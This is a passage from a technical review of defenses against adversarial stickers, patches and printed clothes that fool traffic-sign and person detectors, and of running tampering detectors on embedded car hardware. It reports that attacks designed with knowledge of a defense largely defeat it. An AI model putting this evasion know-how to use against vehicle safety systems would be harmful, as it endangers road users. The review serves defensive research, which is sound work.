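Adversarial training seemed almost perfect until the attacker took it into account. IDBD and LGS also lost most of their effect, although the team hadn't used either in designing the clothes. Neither NAPGuard nor Segment and Complete made a difference with any of the clothes, probably because both look for patches and the pattern covered most of the body. NAPGuard also gave the weakest protection of the three patch-finding tools that Ma and colleagues tested on their sign posters, though it left 97% of genuine signs detectable.

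These defenses hide or suppress suspicious areas rather than flag them, so the results are not detection rates. Clothes also give the attacker much more area than a sticker on a sign. In a digital test of FNC by Zhang and colleagues, making the patch 1.5 times as wide eliminated protection against informed attacks but not against unaware ones. By analogy, whole-sign posters should be harder to defend against than small stickers.

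*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defenses on images of people and also found that attacks designed with knowledge of the defense could largely get past them. Defenses that involved randomness, complex models or properties common to all patches resisted these attacks better. The physical tests used 30 printed patches and 540 video frames, but those patches were not designed to defeat the defenses.

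*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) has the same gap. It tested informed attacks digitally, but its physical test used existing videos of printed clothes designed against an undefended network. The paper calls this setting "weaker but more realistic", which is a fair reason to use it. The defense completely stopped the attacks from both kinds of printed clothes, but that result doesn't show how it would perform against clothes designed to defeat it.

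Attackers do not always need to know the defense to evade it. *IAP* (2025) computed inconspicuous patches against a classifier alone, and in digital tests these patches got past six patch defenses with high success rates. An older, conspicuous patch succeeded between 0% and 47% of the time against the same defenses.

### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection can't be much easier than correct classification, at least for small changes and with unlimited computing time. The theorem has three premises:

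1. A distance measures how much two images differ, and it obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. The largest change in any pixel value is a distance of this kind.
2. The classifier and detector form one system, which gives each image either a label or a flag.
3. The system is robust for a clean image x up to distance ε. This means that x itself gets the correct label, and every image within ε of x gets either the correct label or a flag.

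One can use such a system to build a classifier that never flags an image and correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x. The classifier uses the system's label for any image the system doesn't flag. If the system flags an image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system doesn't flag, and uses the system's label for that one.

Suppose images lie at whole-number positions on a line, with a clean 30 sign at 0 and a clean 80 sign at 10. The system also flags every position outside this table.

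| Position | −1 to 1 | 2 to 8 | 9 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's answer | 30 | Flag | 80 |

The system is robust up to ε = 8, because no position within 8 of the clean 30 sign gets the label 80, and none within 8 of the clean 80 sign gets the label 30. If an attacker moves the 30 sign by ε/2, to position 4, the system flags it and the new classifier searches positions 0 to 8. Only positions 0 and 1 have no flag, and both are labeled 30, so the answer is correct. If the attacker moved the sign to 5, the search would cover 1 to 9 and find both labels, so the guarantee only extends to ε/2.

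The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose an attacker moves x to an image x̂ no more than ε/2 away. If the system doesn't flag x̂, its label is correct by the third premise. If it does, the search will find at least one image without a flag, because x itself is within reach. Any image x′ that the search finds satisfies

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

By the third premise, x′ has the correct label. So if the system is robust for all but a fraction β of clean images, the new classifier's error rate under changes of up to ε/2 is at most β.

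The search is far too slow for practical use. If each of the 7,500 values in a 50 by 50 color crop could change by up to 4 brightness levels, the number of images to check would have more than 7,000 digits. Tramèr also proved that, conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε, but this detector is also very slow.

### What the theorem says about published results

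Researchers have worked on robust classifiers for years and made slow progress, so a detection result that implies a far better classifier deserves suspicion. To make the comparison, Tramèr used a simple bound:

share of failures ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's normal error rate

Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a more accurate classifier than the best one known at the time. The results for feature squeezing, one of the 12, implied at least 67% accuracy on a large set of photographs, compared with 54% for the best classifier at half the distance. Most of the 14 detectors had never been tested against an attacker who knew the detector, and researchers later broke many of them.

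The same bound applies to the image autoencoder from Martinović's team. At ε = 0.1, it missed 6.1% of attacked crops, its false positive rate was about 5%, and the classifier got 1.2% of clean crops wrong, for a total of 12.3%. If that total held for every attack of that strength, it would imply a sign classifier with about 88% accuracy under any noise of up to ε = 0.05, or 13 brightness levels. The best classifier of small color photographs in Tramèr's comparison had 44% accuracy at that strength. Signs are easier to classify, which could explain part of the gap. A more likely explanation is that the autoencoder would do worse against other attacks than it did against FGSM and PGD, which took no account of it.

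The theorem doesn't rule out useful detection of stickers. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size doesn't obey it. One small patch can cover a sticker at the top of a sign, and another can cover a sticker at the bottom, but no single small patch covers both, so the step in the proof that adds ε/2 and ε/2 fails. The theorem also concerns the worst possible change. A detector that catches most of the stickers people actually use would be valuable even if a perfect attacker could get past it.

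### What a physical attacker still has to overcome

An attack pattern on a real sign has to work after printing and from many distances and angles, while also keeping the anomaly score low. Two teams have measured parts of this. Zheng and colleagues found that printed patches lost much of their effect with distance, as the network's average precision in finding people rose from 60% to 85% over distances up to 9 m. Brighter light also weakened the patches. Zhang and colleagues tested clothes designed against two defenses on nine defenses. Attack success fell with distance for seven of the nine, but it stayed above 20% for all nine at every distance. From directly in front, it was above 80% for all nine. Neither team tested in rain, fog or snow.

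A physical attacker also can't query the car freely. Someone who owns the same model can show it altered signs, but this is slow, and the dashboard displays a speed limit, not an anomaly score. Wang's team measured a low success rate on production cars, which suggests that not knowing the recognition system is a real obstacle. It is less clear whether not knowing the detector makes an attack much harder still, since the digital attacks of 2017 and the printed clothes both worked on defenses that the attackers couldn't access.

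Having to pass several checks may be a larger obstacle for attackers. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the objects found by a detection network with those found by a segmentation network. For each network, it calculates the share of objects that the other network also finds in the same place and with the same label. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, and a low score raises a flag. If one network finds 10 objects, the other finds 8, and 6 match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

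On 1,000 driving images with PGD noise aimed at one network, the best pairs of networks reached an AUROC of 0.999. The team then attacked one pair with noise designed to fool both networks in the same way. The average score was 0.91 for clean images, at most 0.10 under the simple attacks, and 0.52 under the informed attack. The AUROC under the informed attack was still 0.95, although both networks had become nearly useless at finding objects. This is one of the best results against an informed attacker, but the team thought its attack could be improved, so 0.95 may be an upper estimate.

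Chen and colleagues also drove a test car toward a printed stop sign, starting 50 m away. At 25 and 20 m, the detection network failed to recognize the sign, but the segmentation network still found it, and the check raised a flag. They had designed the sign to fool only the detection network. Published tests that combine a printed sign, a tampering detector and an attacker who knows that detector are very hard to find. PatchBlock's developers acknowledge that such attackers may reduce its margin.

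Adding checks helps only if they fail on different images. In separate tests, the clothes from Zhang's team defeated adversarial training in 65% of frames and IDBD in 70%. A system that used both, and needed only one of them to find the person, would fail in at least 34% of frames and perhaps as many as 65%.

### Guarantees against any attacker

A certificate like PatchCleanser's holds no matter what the attacker knows. For the ResNet-50 that Saxena and colleagues trained on masked signs, 60.0% of crops are certified, and accuracy is 85.7% against patches designed for the undefended network. Accuracy against a perfectly informed attacker must therefore lie between these two figures.

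On a sign 60 cm wide with the usual margin, the guarantee covers one square sticker up to about 11 cm across. It doesn't cover a larger sticker, two stickers or a poster.

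## Speed and accuracy measured on embedded processors

A detector is useful only if it flags a tampered sign before the car acts on it. PatchCleanser, for example, runs the classifier between 36 and 666 times for each crop. Whether a car has time for that depends on its processor as well as the number of calculations.

### What determines latency

Most of the arithmetic in an image network consists of multiplying values by weights and adding up the results. Take a layer that slides 3 by 3 filters over a map of 64 by 64 positions, with 32 channels going in and 32 coming out. It needs

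3 × 3 × 32 × 32 × 64 × 64 = 37.7 million

multiply-adds, or 75.5 million operations, since each multiply-add counts as two. Nvidia rates the current Jetson Orin Nano at 33 trillion operations per second (33 TOPS) for ordinary networks that use 8-bit numbers. At that rate, the layer would take 2.3 microseconds.

The layer also reads about 131,000 values from memory, writes as many back and fetches its 9,000 weights. With 8-bit numbers, that is 271 kilobytes of data. Moving it at the board's nominal 102 gigabytes per second takes 2.7 microseconds, slightly longer than the arithmetic. The transfer and the arithmetic can overlap, and small feature maps may stay in fast memory on the chip.

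Before the graphics processor can run a layer, the main processor has to launch it, which usually takes several microseconds however small the layer is. If a detector has ten layers like this one and each launch takes 10 microseconds, the launches take 100 microseconds and the arithmetic only 23. Launches therefore take most of the time for small crops, and a network with half the arithmetic may be hardly any faster. Processing several crops in one call reduces the launch time per crop, as does merging layers. TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks, merges layers automatically, according to *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026).

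Some boards also have a neural accelerator, which is efficient but runs only certain operations. In *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines*, Raju (2026) moved a classifier to the neural accelerators of a Jetson Orin NX; the smaller Orin Nano has none. These accelerators could not run fully connected layers or a common form of averaging. The software can run unsupported layers on the graphics processor instead, but the data must then move between the two processors. Raju avoided this by replacing the fully connected layer with an equivalent convolution. Many autoencoders have a fully connected layer at their narrowest point and would need the same change.

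Once the whole classifier ran on the accelerator, a batch of 16 crops took 19.7 milliseconds to compute and less than half a millisecond to copy. The batch size was fixed, so a single crop took as long as 16. Copying should matter even less on the Orin Nano, because its main and graphics processors share memory, as Mishra and colleagues point out.

Competition between networks reduced performance more. Raju used a detection network to find people in 720p video and ran the classifier on the cropped images, with the board limited to 25 watts.

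| Networks running | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Detection network alone | 27.5 | 36 ms |
| With one classifier on the graphics processor | 19.0 | 53 ms |
| With two classifiers on the graphics processor | 15.3 | 65 ms |
| With one or two classifiers on separate accelerators | 25.0 | 40 ms |

When run alone, the classifier was faster on the graphics processor than on the accelerator, but on the graphics processor it took processing time from the detection network. Using the accelerators avoided this but delayed each result by one frame. An anomaly detector that scores sign crops would add a load similar to that of a second classifier.

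Raju's timings also give a rough estimate of how long PatchCleanser would take with a classifier of that size. Its 36 masked crops would fill three batches and take about 60 milliseconds. All 666 combinations would take 42 batches, or 0.8 seconds.

### Making a detector smaller

*Quantization* usually means storing weights and intermediate values in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32. This reduces memory traffic and lets the processor use its fastest arithmetic. To set it up, developers run sample images through the network, record the range of values in each layer and divide that range into 256 levels.

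Running a network at lower numerical precision isn't always faster, because the processor has to convert values between formats, and in some networks the conversions take more time than the faster arithmetic saves.

*Pruning* removes weights that contribute little. Setting scattered weights to zero saves little time, since the processor usually still multiplies by them. Removing whole channels saves time, as does arranging the zeros in a regular pattern that the hardware can skip. Nvidia's advertised figure of 67 TOPS for the Orin Nano assumes that half the weights are zero in such a pattern. A heavily pruned autoencoder will tend to rebuild clean signs less accurately, which raises their anomaly scores and can hide the effect of a small sticker.

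*Distillation* trains a small network to reproduce a large one's output. *Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation (KD) for Retinal Fundus Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) reduced a network for eye photographs from 85.8 million weights to 2.2 million, while keeping about 93% of its performance, so that it would fit on a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker board. The researchers then quantized the small network, but the file size didn't change, and they suspect the quantized version was never saved. The file was 8.79 megabytes, or about four bytes per weight, which is consistent with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Any speed measured on that file would have been the unquantized network's.

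If a small network is distilled from a large tampering detector using only clean signs, its scores will match the large network's on clean signs, but the training does not ensure that they match on tampered ones. A test on clean signs would not reveal any difference.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to lower the resolution. Halving the width and height of a crop cuts the arithmetic in a convolutional network to about a quarter. But each new pixel averages four old ones, so adversarial noise partly cancels out. If the changes to neighboring pixels are independent, the squared error that the noise adds also falls to a quarter. In the earlier example of an autoencoder with a threshold of 0.009, noise with ε = 0.1 raised the score from 0.004 to 0.014. At half the resolution, the same noise would raise the score to only 0.0065, and the detector would miss it unless clean scores also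 fell enough to allow a lower threshold. The noise might also harm the classifier less, but only if the classifier uses the smaller crop too.

### Rounding and the threshold

If a layer's values lie between a and b, 8 bits divide that range into steps of

Δ = (b − a) / 255

and rounding to the nearest step adds an average squared error of about Δ²/12. This is the part of the error that *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) describes as fixed by the step size. The other part comes from clipping, because values outside the range get the nearest value inside it. Developers have to balance the two, since a wide range avoids clipping but makes the steps coarser.

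For an image with values from 0 to 1, the rounding error is 0.0000013, which is negligible compared with a clean score of 0.004. For a layer with a range from −8 to 8, which Raju used in one version of the classifier, the error is 0.00033, or 256 times as large. An autoencoder has many layers, and each layer's errors pass through all the later ones.

Suppose that, after all the layers, the rebuilt image differs from the full-precision version by a random error with a typical size of 0.04 per value. If this error is unrelated to the autoencoder's own mistakes, the squares add up:

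new score ≈ old score + 0.04² = old score + 0.0016

A rounding error of 0.04 raises a clean sign's score from 0.008 to 0.0096, so the detector flags it even though the sign has not changed. The same error would rarely change a class label, because the label depends only on which class scores highest. If the classifier gives 0.97 to one class and 0.02 to another, an error of 0.04 leaves the first well ahead. The reconstruction error is a small difference between two nearly equal images, so rounding can account for much of it.

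Developers therefore have to reset the threshold after compressing a detector, using the scores the board produces on clean crops. This corrects the average shift in scores, but not the extra variation between crops. Noise with ε = 0.03 adds only 0.0009 to the score, less than the rounding does in this example. If the rounding error varies much from crop to crop, it will hide noise that faint.

Raju's classifier, which decided whether people had certain attributes, was 94.5% accurate at full precision. Accuracy fell to 75% when the network was quantized using the standard automatic method of choosing ranges. The AUROC for one attribute fell from 0.986 to 0.836, so changing the threshold could not have fully restored performance on that attribute. Setting the ranges by hand restored accuracy to 94.0%, and training the network with simulated rounding raised it to 95.0%.

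### Compressed anomaly detectors on test boards

Recent measurements of compressed image anomaly detectors mostly come from factory inspection. In *EdgeZSAD*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compressed a large detector that finds defects in products it has not seen before and ran it on Qualcomm boards. They stored its weights in 8 bits and its intermediate values nominally in 16. On one board, the time per image fell from 798 to 364 milliseconds and the files shrank from 691 to 357 megabytes.

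The compressed detector was slightly less accurate, and Cho's team traced most of the loss to one kind of value in the network's 24 attention blocks. The conversion software had given these values ranges 2 to 36 times as wide as necessary, which left most of the available levels unused. Narrowing the ranges recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and added 12 milliseconds of processing time.

The team set a separate threshold for each version so that each flagged 30 of 608 normal photographs, or 4.9%. It then tested the versions on two other collections of product photographs, MVTec AD and VisA.

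| Version | MVTec AD: detection rate | MVTec AD: false positive rate | VisA: detection rate | VisA: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 79.7% | 10.1% | 52.5% | 10.3% |
| Quantized | 78.8% | 7.6% | 52.1% | 9.7% |
| Quantized, with narrower ranges | 80.0% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 10.4% |

Even with a new threshold, quantization made the detector less sensitive, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more defects. A developer who looked only at the false positive rate might have mistaken this for an improvement. Changing the products had a larger effect, raising the false positive rate to roughly twice the intended level in most cases. Foreign signs might affect a sign detector similarly.

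Memory can be a tighter limit than time for detectors that store statistics about normal images. PaDiM fits a distribution to the features at each image position and normally records how every feature varies with every other, which takes 5,050 numbers per position for 100 features. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) kept only the variation of each feature on its own, which would take 100 numbers. In a version that learns one product after another, peak memory fell from 98 to 46.67 megabytes. The F1 score for marking defective pixels rose from 0.34 to 0.41, probably because the new version also kept separate statistics for each product. The same approach might suit traffic signs, with one set of statistics for each class of sign.

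### What published latencies measure

Timings labeled "edge" do not always come from a small processor. *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge* (2026) measured time and memory on a desktop Intel processor to simulate an edge device. This is good enough for comparing two detectors, but not for predicting how either would run in a car. Memory figures can also be incomplete. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) timed its networks on a real Jetson Nano but calculated memory from the model's stored parameters, which leaves out the working memory needed to run it.

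*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a paper on fruit picking, used a more careful procedure. The researchers fixed the clock speeds of an Orin Nano, kept its cooling and power settings constant, and created the quantized networks on the board itself. They used only training images to choose the 8-bit ranges, and timed image preprocessing, inference and postprocessing both separately and together. Cho's timings cover only the network, but cropping and resizing a sign could take a detector longer than scoring it.

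Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, examined 203 papers on anomaly detection in connected and automated vehicles and found that only 18 reported latency. The reported latencies ranged from 0.06 to 6,000 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than a millimeter in the shortest of these times and 83 meters in the longest.

The range is so wide partly because the detectors do different jobs. The fastest one checks messages on the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units, and these messages are tiny compared with images. Solaas and colleagues also define latency as the time from the start of an anomaly until its detection, so it can include time spent waiting for more data as well as computing time. Nobody had tested any of the reviewed models in a real-world setting.

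### PatchBlock on the Orin Nano

No published study seems to have run a deep network for detecting tampered traffic signs on an embedded board and measured both speed and accuracy. Mishra's team ran sign recognition on an embedded board, but without a tampering detector. PatchBlock is the best-documented defense against adversarial patches on such boards, but it does not use a deep network and has not been tested on signs.

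Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, designed it to process images on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the recognition network. It divides the image into chunks with a sliding window, 50 pixels wide in the preferred setting, and calculates how closely the pixel values in each chunk are related to those in neighboring chunks. The measure is *mutual information*:

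I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs. The result is zero if the values in the two chunks are statistically independent. The team found that chunks containing an adversarial patch have unusually high mutual information. Comparing each chunk only with its neighbors, rather than with the whole image, reduced the time for this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

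An *isolation forest* then looks for unusual chunks by repeatedly splitting the data and counting the cuts needed to separate each chunk from the rest. Among the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, a single random cut between the smallest and the largest isolates 5.0 in 92.5% of cases, while isolating 1.1 takes at least two cuts. PatchBlock chooses its cuts deliberately instead of at random, so it needs fewer.

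PatchBlock weakens the most unusual chunks using *singular value decomposition*, which rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. PatchBlock keeps the strongest patterns, up to 85% or 90% of the information, and drops the rest. This weakens the fine structure that misleads the network, while the chunk still looks roughly the same.

On the Orin Nano, an adversarial patch reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common classifier, from 78.6% to 3.1% on everyday photographs. PatchBlock raised accuracy to 66.0%. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 84.0% to almost zero, then recovered to 78.1% with PatchBlock. In a person-detection test, the score fell from 100% to 14.28% and recovered to 92.86%. Those last two figures equal 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small.

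The next table converts the times to distances at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second. Chattopadhyay's team did not name the device it used to compare PatchBlock with Jedi, but PatchBlock's time there matches its time on the Orin Nano.

| Task | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 0.072 s | 1.0 m |
| PatchBlock, classification (224×224 pixels) | 0.317 s | 4.4 m |
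| Jedi, in the same comparison | 1.133 s | 15.7 m |
| PatchBlock, person detection (416×416 pixels) | 1.384 s | 19.2 m |

PatchBlock can process about three small images per second on the Orin Nano, or fewer than one at the size used for person detection, while a camera like the one behind the German benchmark delivers 25. The more powerful Jetson Orin took 0.20 and 0.78 seconds per image at these two sizes, which is still much too slow. These figures don't support the team's description of PatchBlock as suitable for real-time use, if "real-time" means keeping up with a camera.

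Running PatchBlock and the recognition network on separate processors doesn't remove the delay, because the network has to wait for the repaired image. The slower step limits how many images can be processed per second. The team suggests batching two to four images to keep the graphics processor busy. This helps only if the main processor can work on several images at once, and the first image in each batch may have to wait for the others.

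A weaker definition of "real-time" could be finishing while the sign is still in view. PatchBlock might process a single image of a sign in that time, depending on the car's speed and how far away the sign is when first detected. Running PatchBlock on sign crops could be faster than running it on the whole frame, but it would need different settings, because a 50 by 50 crop holds only one chunk of the preferred size, with no neighboring chunks to compare it to.

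PatchBlock also used less energy than Jedi, at 15.83 joules per batch compared with 48.87. However, these values came from power sensors on a laptop, so they don't show how much energy PatchBlock would use on a board in a car. PatchBlock also has no false positive rate, because it modifies the highest-scoring share of chunks in every image, whether or not the image contains a patch, and never classifies an image as clean. To turn it into an anomaly detector, a developer would have to set a threshold on the chunk scores and test it on untampered signs.

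### Detecting anomalies with the classifier itself

A car could avoid a separate detector if the recognition network also produced the anomaly score. Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this by replacing a network's final layers with one that measures distances. The layer stores a typical set of features W for each class and calculates how far the features of a new image, f(x), are from each:

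dₖ = ‖f(x) − Wₖ‖²

The nearest class becomes the label. The network also calculates the probability that the image belongs to no class:

P(none) = 1 / [(1 + e^(λ−d₁)) · (1 + e^(λ−d₂)) · …]

Here λ is a constant. If λ is 5 and there are ten classes, an image at distance 10 from all of them gets a probability of 0.94. If the image is at distance 0 from one class and 10 from the other nine, the probability is 0.006.

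Burruss and colleagues used the network to steer a one-tenth-scale model car around an indoor track. They divided the steering angles into ten classes and placed black lines across the track to mislead the network. In a test on 908 normal images and 120 with lines, the network detected 90.8% of the images with lines. Its F1 score was 93.53%, compared with 89.24% for an autoencoder. Its precision of 96.4% implies about four false alarms among the normal images, a false positive rate of around 0.4%. However, the team had chosen the threshold after looking at the same images. Without a threshold, the network rejected 25% of the normal images.

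The network took 44 milliseconds per image, compared with 65.4 for the ordinary steering network plus 53 for the autoencoder. But these times come from a desktop computer with four Titan Xp graphics cards, not from the Raspberry Pi 3 that drove the car. The desktop version used 1.1 gigabytes of memory, more than the Raspberry Pi 3's 1 gigabyte. On the track, the car stopped safely or stayed on course in 10 of 12 runs, so the detector was evidently fast enough for a car moving at half a meter per second, though a real car at 50 km/h moves 28 times as fast.

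The method should be easier to apply to sign recognition than to steering, because signs are already divided into classes. Burruss's team trained a version on German traffic signs, but tested it only against poisoned training data. A manufacturer would also have to retrain the sign classifier with the new layer and check that it still classifies clean signs as accurately as before.

### Checking the image and the hardware

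Much simpler measurements can sometimes reveal adversarial noise. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust (2026) used a Jetson AGX Orin, one of the most powerful boards in the series, to run a network that marks ships in satellite pictures. For each picture, they recorded image statistics, such as texture and the strength of fine detail; the network's outputs and running times; and the board's power use, temperature and processor load.

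For each kind of attack, each group had its own classifier, trained on 14,000 pictures and tested on 6,000 others, half of them clean. The table shows the detection rate, followed by the false positive rate.

| Data used | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | 99.8%, 0.5% | 100%, 0.2% |
| Network outputs and running times | 57.8%, 24.1% | 93.9%, 25.0% |
| Hardware readings | 47.7%, 48.6% | 47.4%, 48.2% |

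The hardware readings were no better than guessing at telling attacked pictures from clean ones. This makes sense because a network performs nearly the same operations whatever the pixel values are. The readings also covered every program on the board, so background activity could have hidden any small difference. Bouhlal and Brust alternated between clean and attacked versions of each picture to keep a warming processor from distorting the comparison.

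The image statistics worked very well without a deep network. But each classifier was tested on the same attack it had trained on, and satellite pictures of the sea are more uniform than street scenes. The result is good evidence that simple statistics can detect familiar noise, but not that they can detect a sticker. Bouhlal and Brust call their system real-time but give no latency for the detector. They converted the ship network to 16-bit numbers, but it performed worse, so they went back to the original version.

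### A cheap check before a costly one

Since few signs need close examination, a car can run a fast check on every crop and a slower one only on those that look suspicious. If the fast check takes time c₁, the slow one takes c₂, and the fast check passes on a share p of the crops, the average time is

c₁ + p · c₂

*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023), which tested detectors on attacked American road signs, reports times of 18, 23 and 49 milliseconds for three of them. If the fastest detector checked every crop and passed 5% of them to the slowest, the average time would be about 20 milliseconds per crop. Each suspicious crop would still take 67 milliseconds, so the average understates the delay for signs that may have been tampered with.

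Requiring both checks to agree reduces false alarms but also lowers the detection rate. If the fast check catches 90% of tampered signs and the slow one confirms 95% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. The slow check can't recover signs that the fast one missed. Developers should therefore set a low threshold for the fast check and accept many false alarms from it, as long as the slow check can clear them in time.

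The 2023 paper instead suggests running the fastest detector on every frame and the slowest on about every third, so that the slow detector can catch tampering the fast one misses. If both share one processor, three frames would take 3 × 18 + 49 = 103 milliseconds, or about 34 per frame. At 25 frames per second, each frame has 40 milliseconds, which would leave 6 for recognizing the sign even if an embedded board could match the published times.

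For the slow check, *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes a vision-language model that examines the scene once or twice per second, outside the main driving system. Such a model could in principle detect that a cleanly printed 80 sign is out of place in front of a school, which a detector of unusual pixels would miss. The team has not tested this or any other kind of sign tampering.

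The tests used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an Nvidia model with about 7 billion weights, on video clips made to train learner drivers to spot hazards. The last column of the table is a simple estimate of the memory needed for the weights.

| Weights | Time | Hazards flagged | Normal scenes flagged | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.485 s | 77.3% | 46.7% | 14 GB |
| 8-bit | 0.787 s | 75.8% | 45.0% | 7 GB |
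| 4-bit | 0.436 s | 10.6% | 10.0% | 3.5 GB |

Storing the weights in 8 bits made the model slower, because the extra conversions took more time than the simpler arithmetic saved. The 4-bit version flagged hazards hardly more often than normal scenes. It had done slightly better than the 8-bit version on single photographs of damaged roads, so a test on still images would not have revealed the problem. Even the 16-bit version raised far too many false alarms, with a precision of 38% against the team's goal of at least 80%.

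All these times come from an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and an embedded board would be much slower. The 16-bit version would not fit in the Orin Nano's 8 gigabytes, and the 8-bit version would leave almost no memory for anything else. The 4-bit version would fit, but it barely distinguishes hazards from normal scenes. Runwal and colleagues plan to test the system next on a research vehicle.

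## Tests on driving video and on the road

Test-bench timings don't reflect conditions in a moving car, where some frames are blurred and the camera, display and logging software take processor time from the networks. The best evidence on sign recognition under these conditions comes from Mishra and colleagues, who tested their system, Edge-TSR, on 50,732 frames of driving video and then on a 55-minute drive. They did not include tampered signs, so their results show how much time and image quality a tampering detector would have, but not how well it would work.

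In these tests, Edge-TSR searched every third frame for signs. It locked a label once at least three of the last five classifications agreed, with an average confidence above 0.6.

### From still images to video

Three of the four test videos were recorded at night on the same Indian roads as the pictures in an earlier sign dataset, with the same cameras and signs. The dataset left out frames with severe glare or motion blur, but the video test included every frame. For mean average precision in the table, a sign counts as found if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. For classification accuracy, a sign that the system never found counts as an error.

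| System | Mean average precision, images | Mean average precision, video | Classification accuracy, images | Classification accuracy, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.0% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 63.0% |
| YOLO-TS | 90.8% | 70.5% | 89.7% | 72.9% |
| LENS-Net | 94.5% | 65.7% | 88.4% | 68.6% |
| Edge-TSR | not given | 73.1% | not given | 75.3% |

The three earlier systems each lost 20 to 30 points of precision. LENS-Net found signs best in the still images but fell behind YOLO-TS on video, so a ranking based on selected pictures may not hold on the road.

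The loss could be larger on unfamiliar roads, because Edge-TSR had trained on pictures from these recordings. On the fourth video, which showed unfamiliar signs, it classified only 37.1% correctly. Some of those signs belonged to none of its 41 classes, so it could not have classified them correctly.

Most of the tampering detectors described so far have been tested only on crops or selected photographs. Their error rates may change on video, but the direction is hard to predict. Glare would probably raise an autoencoder's reconstruction error and cause false alarms. Motion blur removes sharp edges, which are hard to reconstruct, so it might lower the error and cause the detector to miss a sticker.

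Voting and locking together raised Edge-TSR's accuracy from 64.8% to 75.3%. Voting alone raised it only to 65.2%. Locking alone lowered it to 62.6%, because the system locked some labels after a single confident mistake. But when Mishra's team made the same additions to YOLO-TS, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.0%, partly because the tracker dropped some of the signs that YOLO-TS had found.

Locking can also preserve an error. In one video, the classifier labeled a large decorative blue board as a direction sign with 89% confidence, well above the level needed to lock the label. If it misclassified a tampered sign with similar confidence, that wrong label would lock too. A new label can replace a locked one only if its average confidence is more than 0.05 higher. If the system locks a label at 0.95 or above and keeps that figure for comparison, no later label can replace it, since confidence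 can't exceed 1. This would protect a correct label assigned from far away, but it would also make an early error permanent.

### Fifty-five minutes on the road

For the road trial, Mishra and colleagues mounted a Jetson Orin Nano and a 720p webcam on a car's dashboard and drove 26 km through a city and its outskirts, at up to 71 km/h. The system ran without a connection to a data center. The bench figures in the table are for the video of dense city traffic.

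| Measurement | Bench | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 31.63 | 16.18 |
| Finding and tracking signs, per searched frame | 36.77 ms | 65.68 ms |
| Classifying one sign | 21.85 ms | 34.97 ms |
| Average temperature of the graphics processor | 54.3 °C | 48.2 °C |

Finding signs took 79% longer on the road than on the bench, and classifying them took 60% longer. The team suspects camera capture, logging and changes in the processor's clock speed, but it did not measure these effects separately. A tampering detector that takes 10 milliseconds on the bench would take 16 to 18 in the car if it slowed down as much. The team measured processing speed and temperature on this drive but not accuracy, so the accuracy figures all come from recorded video.

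Heat was not a problem. The processor stayed cooler than on the bench, which the team attributes to the car's air conditioning. The processor might run hotter in a closed car in a hot climate.

The board also had spare memory. In the bench test, the system used at most 48% of its 8 gigabytes of shared memory, leaving about 4 gigabytes free. A small autoencoder for crops would need only a tiny part of that.

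Cars on sale often have much less computing power than the Orin Nano, which is rated at 33 trillion operations per second. The team cites the example of the Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite, a chip for a single windshield camera, rated at 5 trillion. The comparison is rough, because manufacturers tune their software closely to their chips. But a tampering detector that is barely fast enough on the Orin Nano would probably be too slow on the smaller chip.

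### Time left for a tampering detector

Mishra's team treats 15 frames per second as the minimum for real-time use. The figure comes from earlier papers, including one on augmented reality on mobile phones, not from an analysis of what driving requires. If a developer accepts it, the time left over is

1000/15 − 1000/16.18 = 66.7 − 61.8 = 4.9 milliseconds per frame

If the tampering detector runs only on every third frame, it can use the spare time from all three frames, a total of 14.6 milliseconds, which it must divide among all the signs in view.

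| Signs in view | Time to check each sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 ms |
| 2 | 7.3 ms |
| 3 | 4.9 ms |
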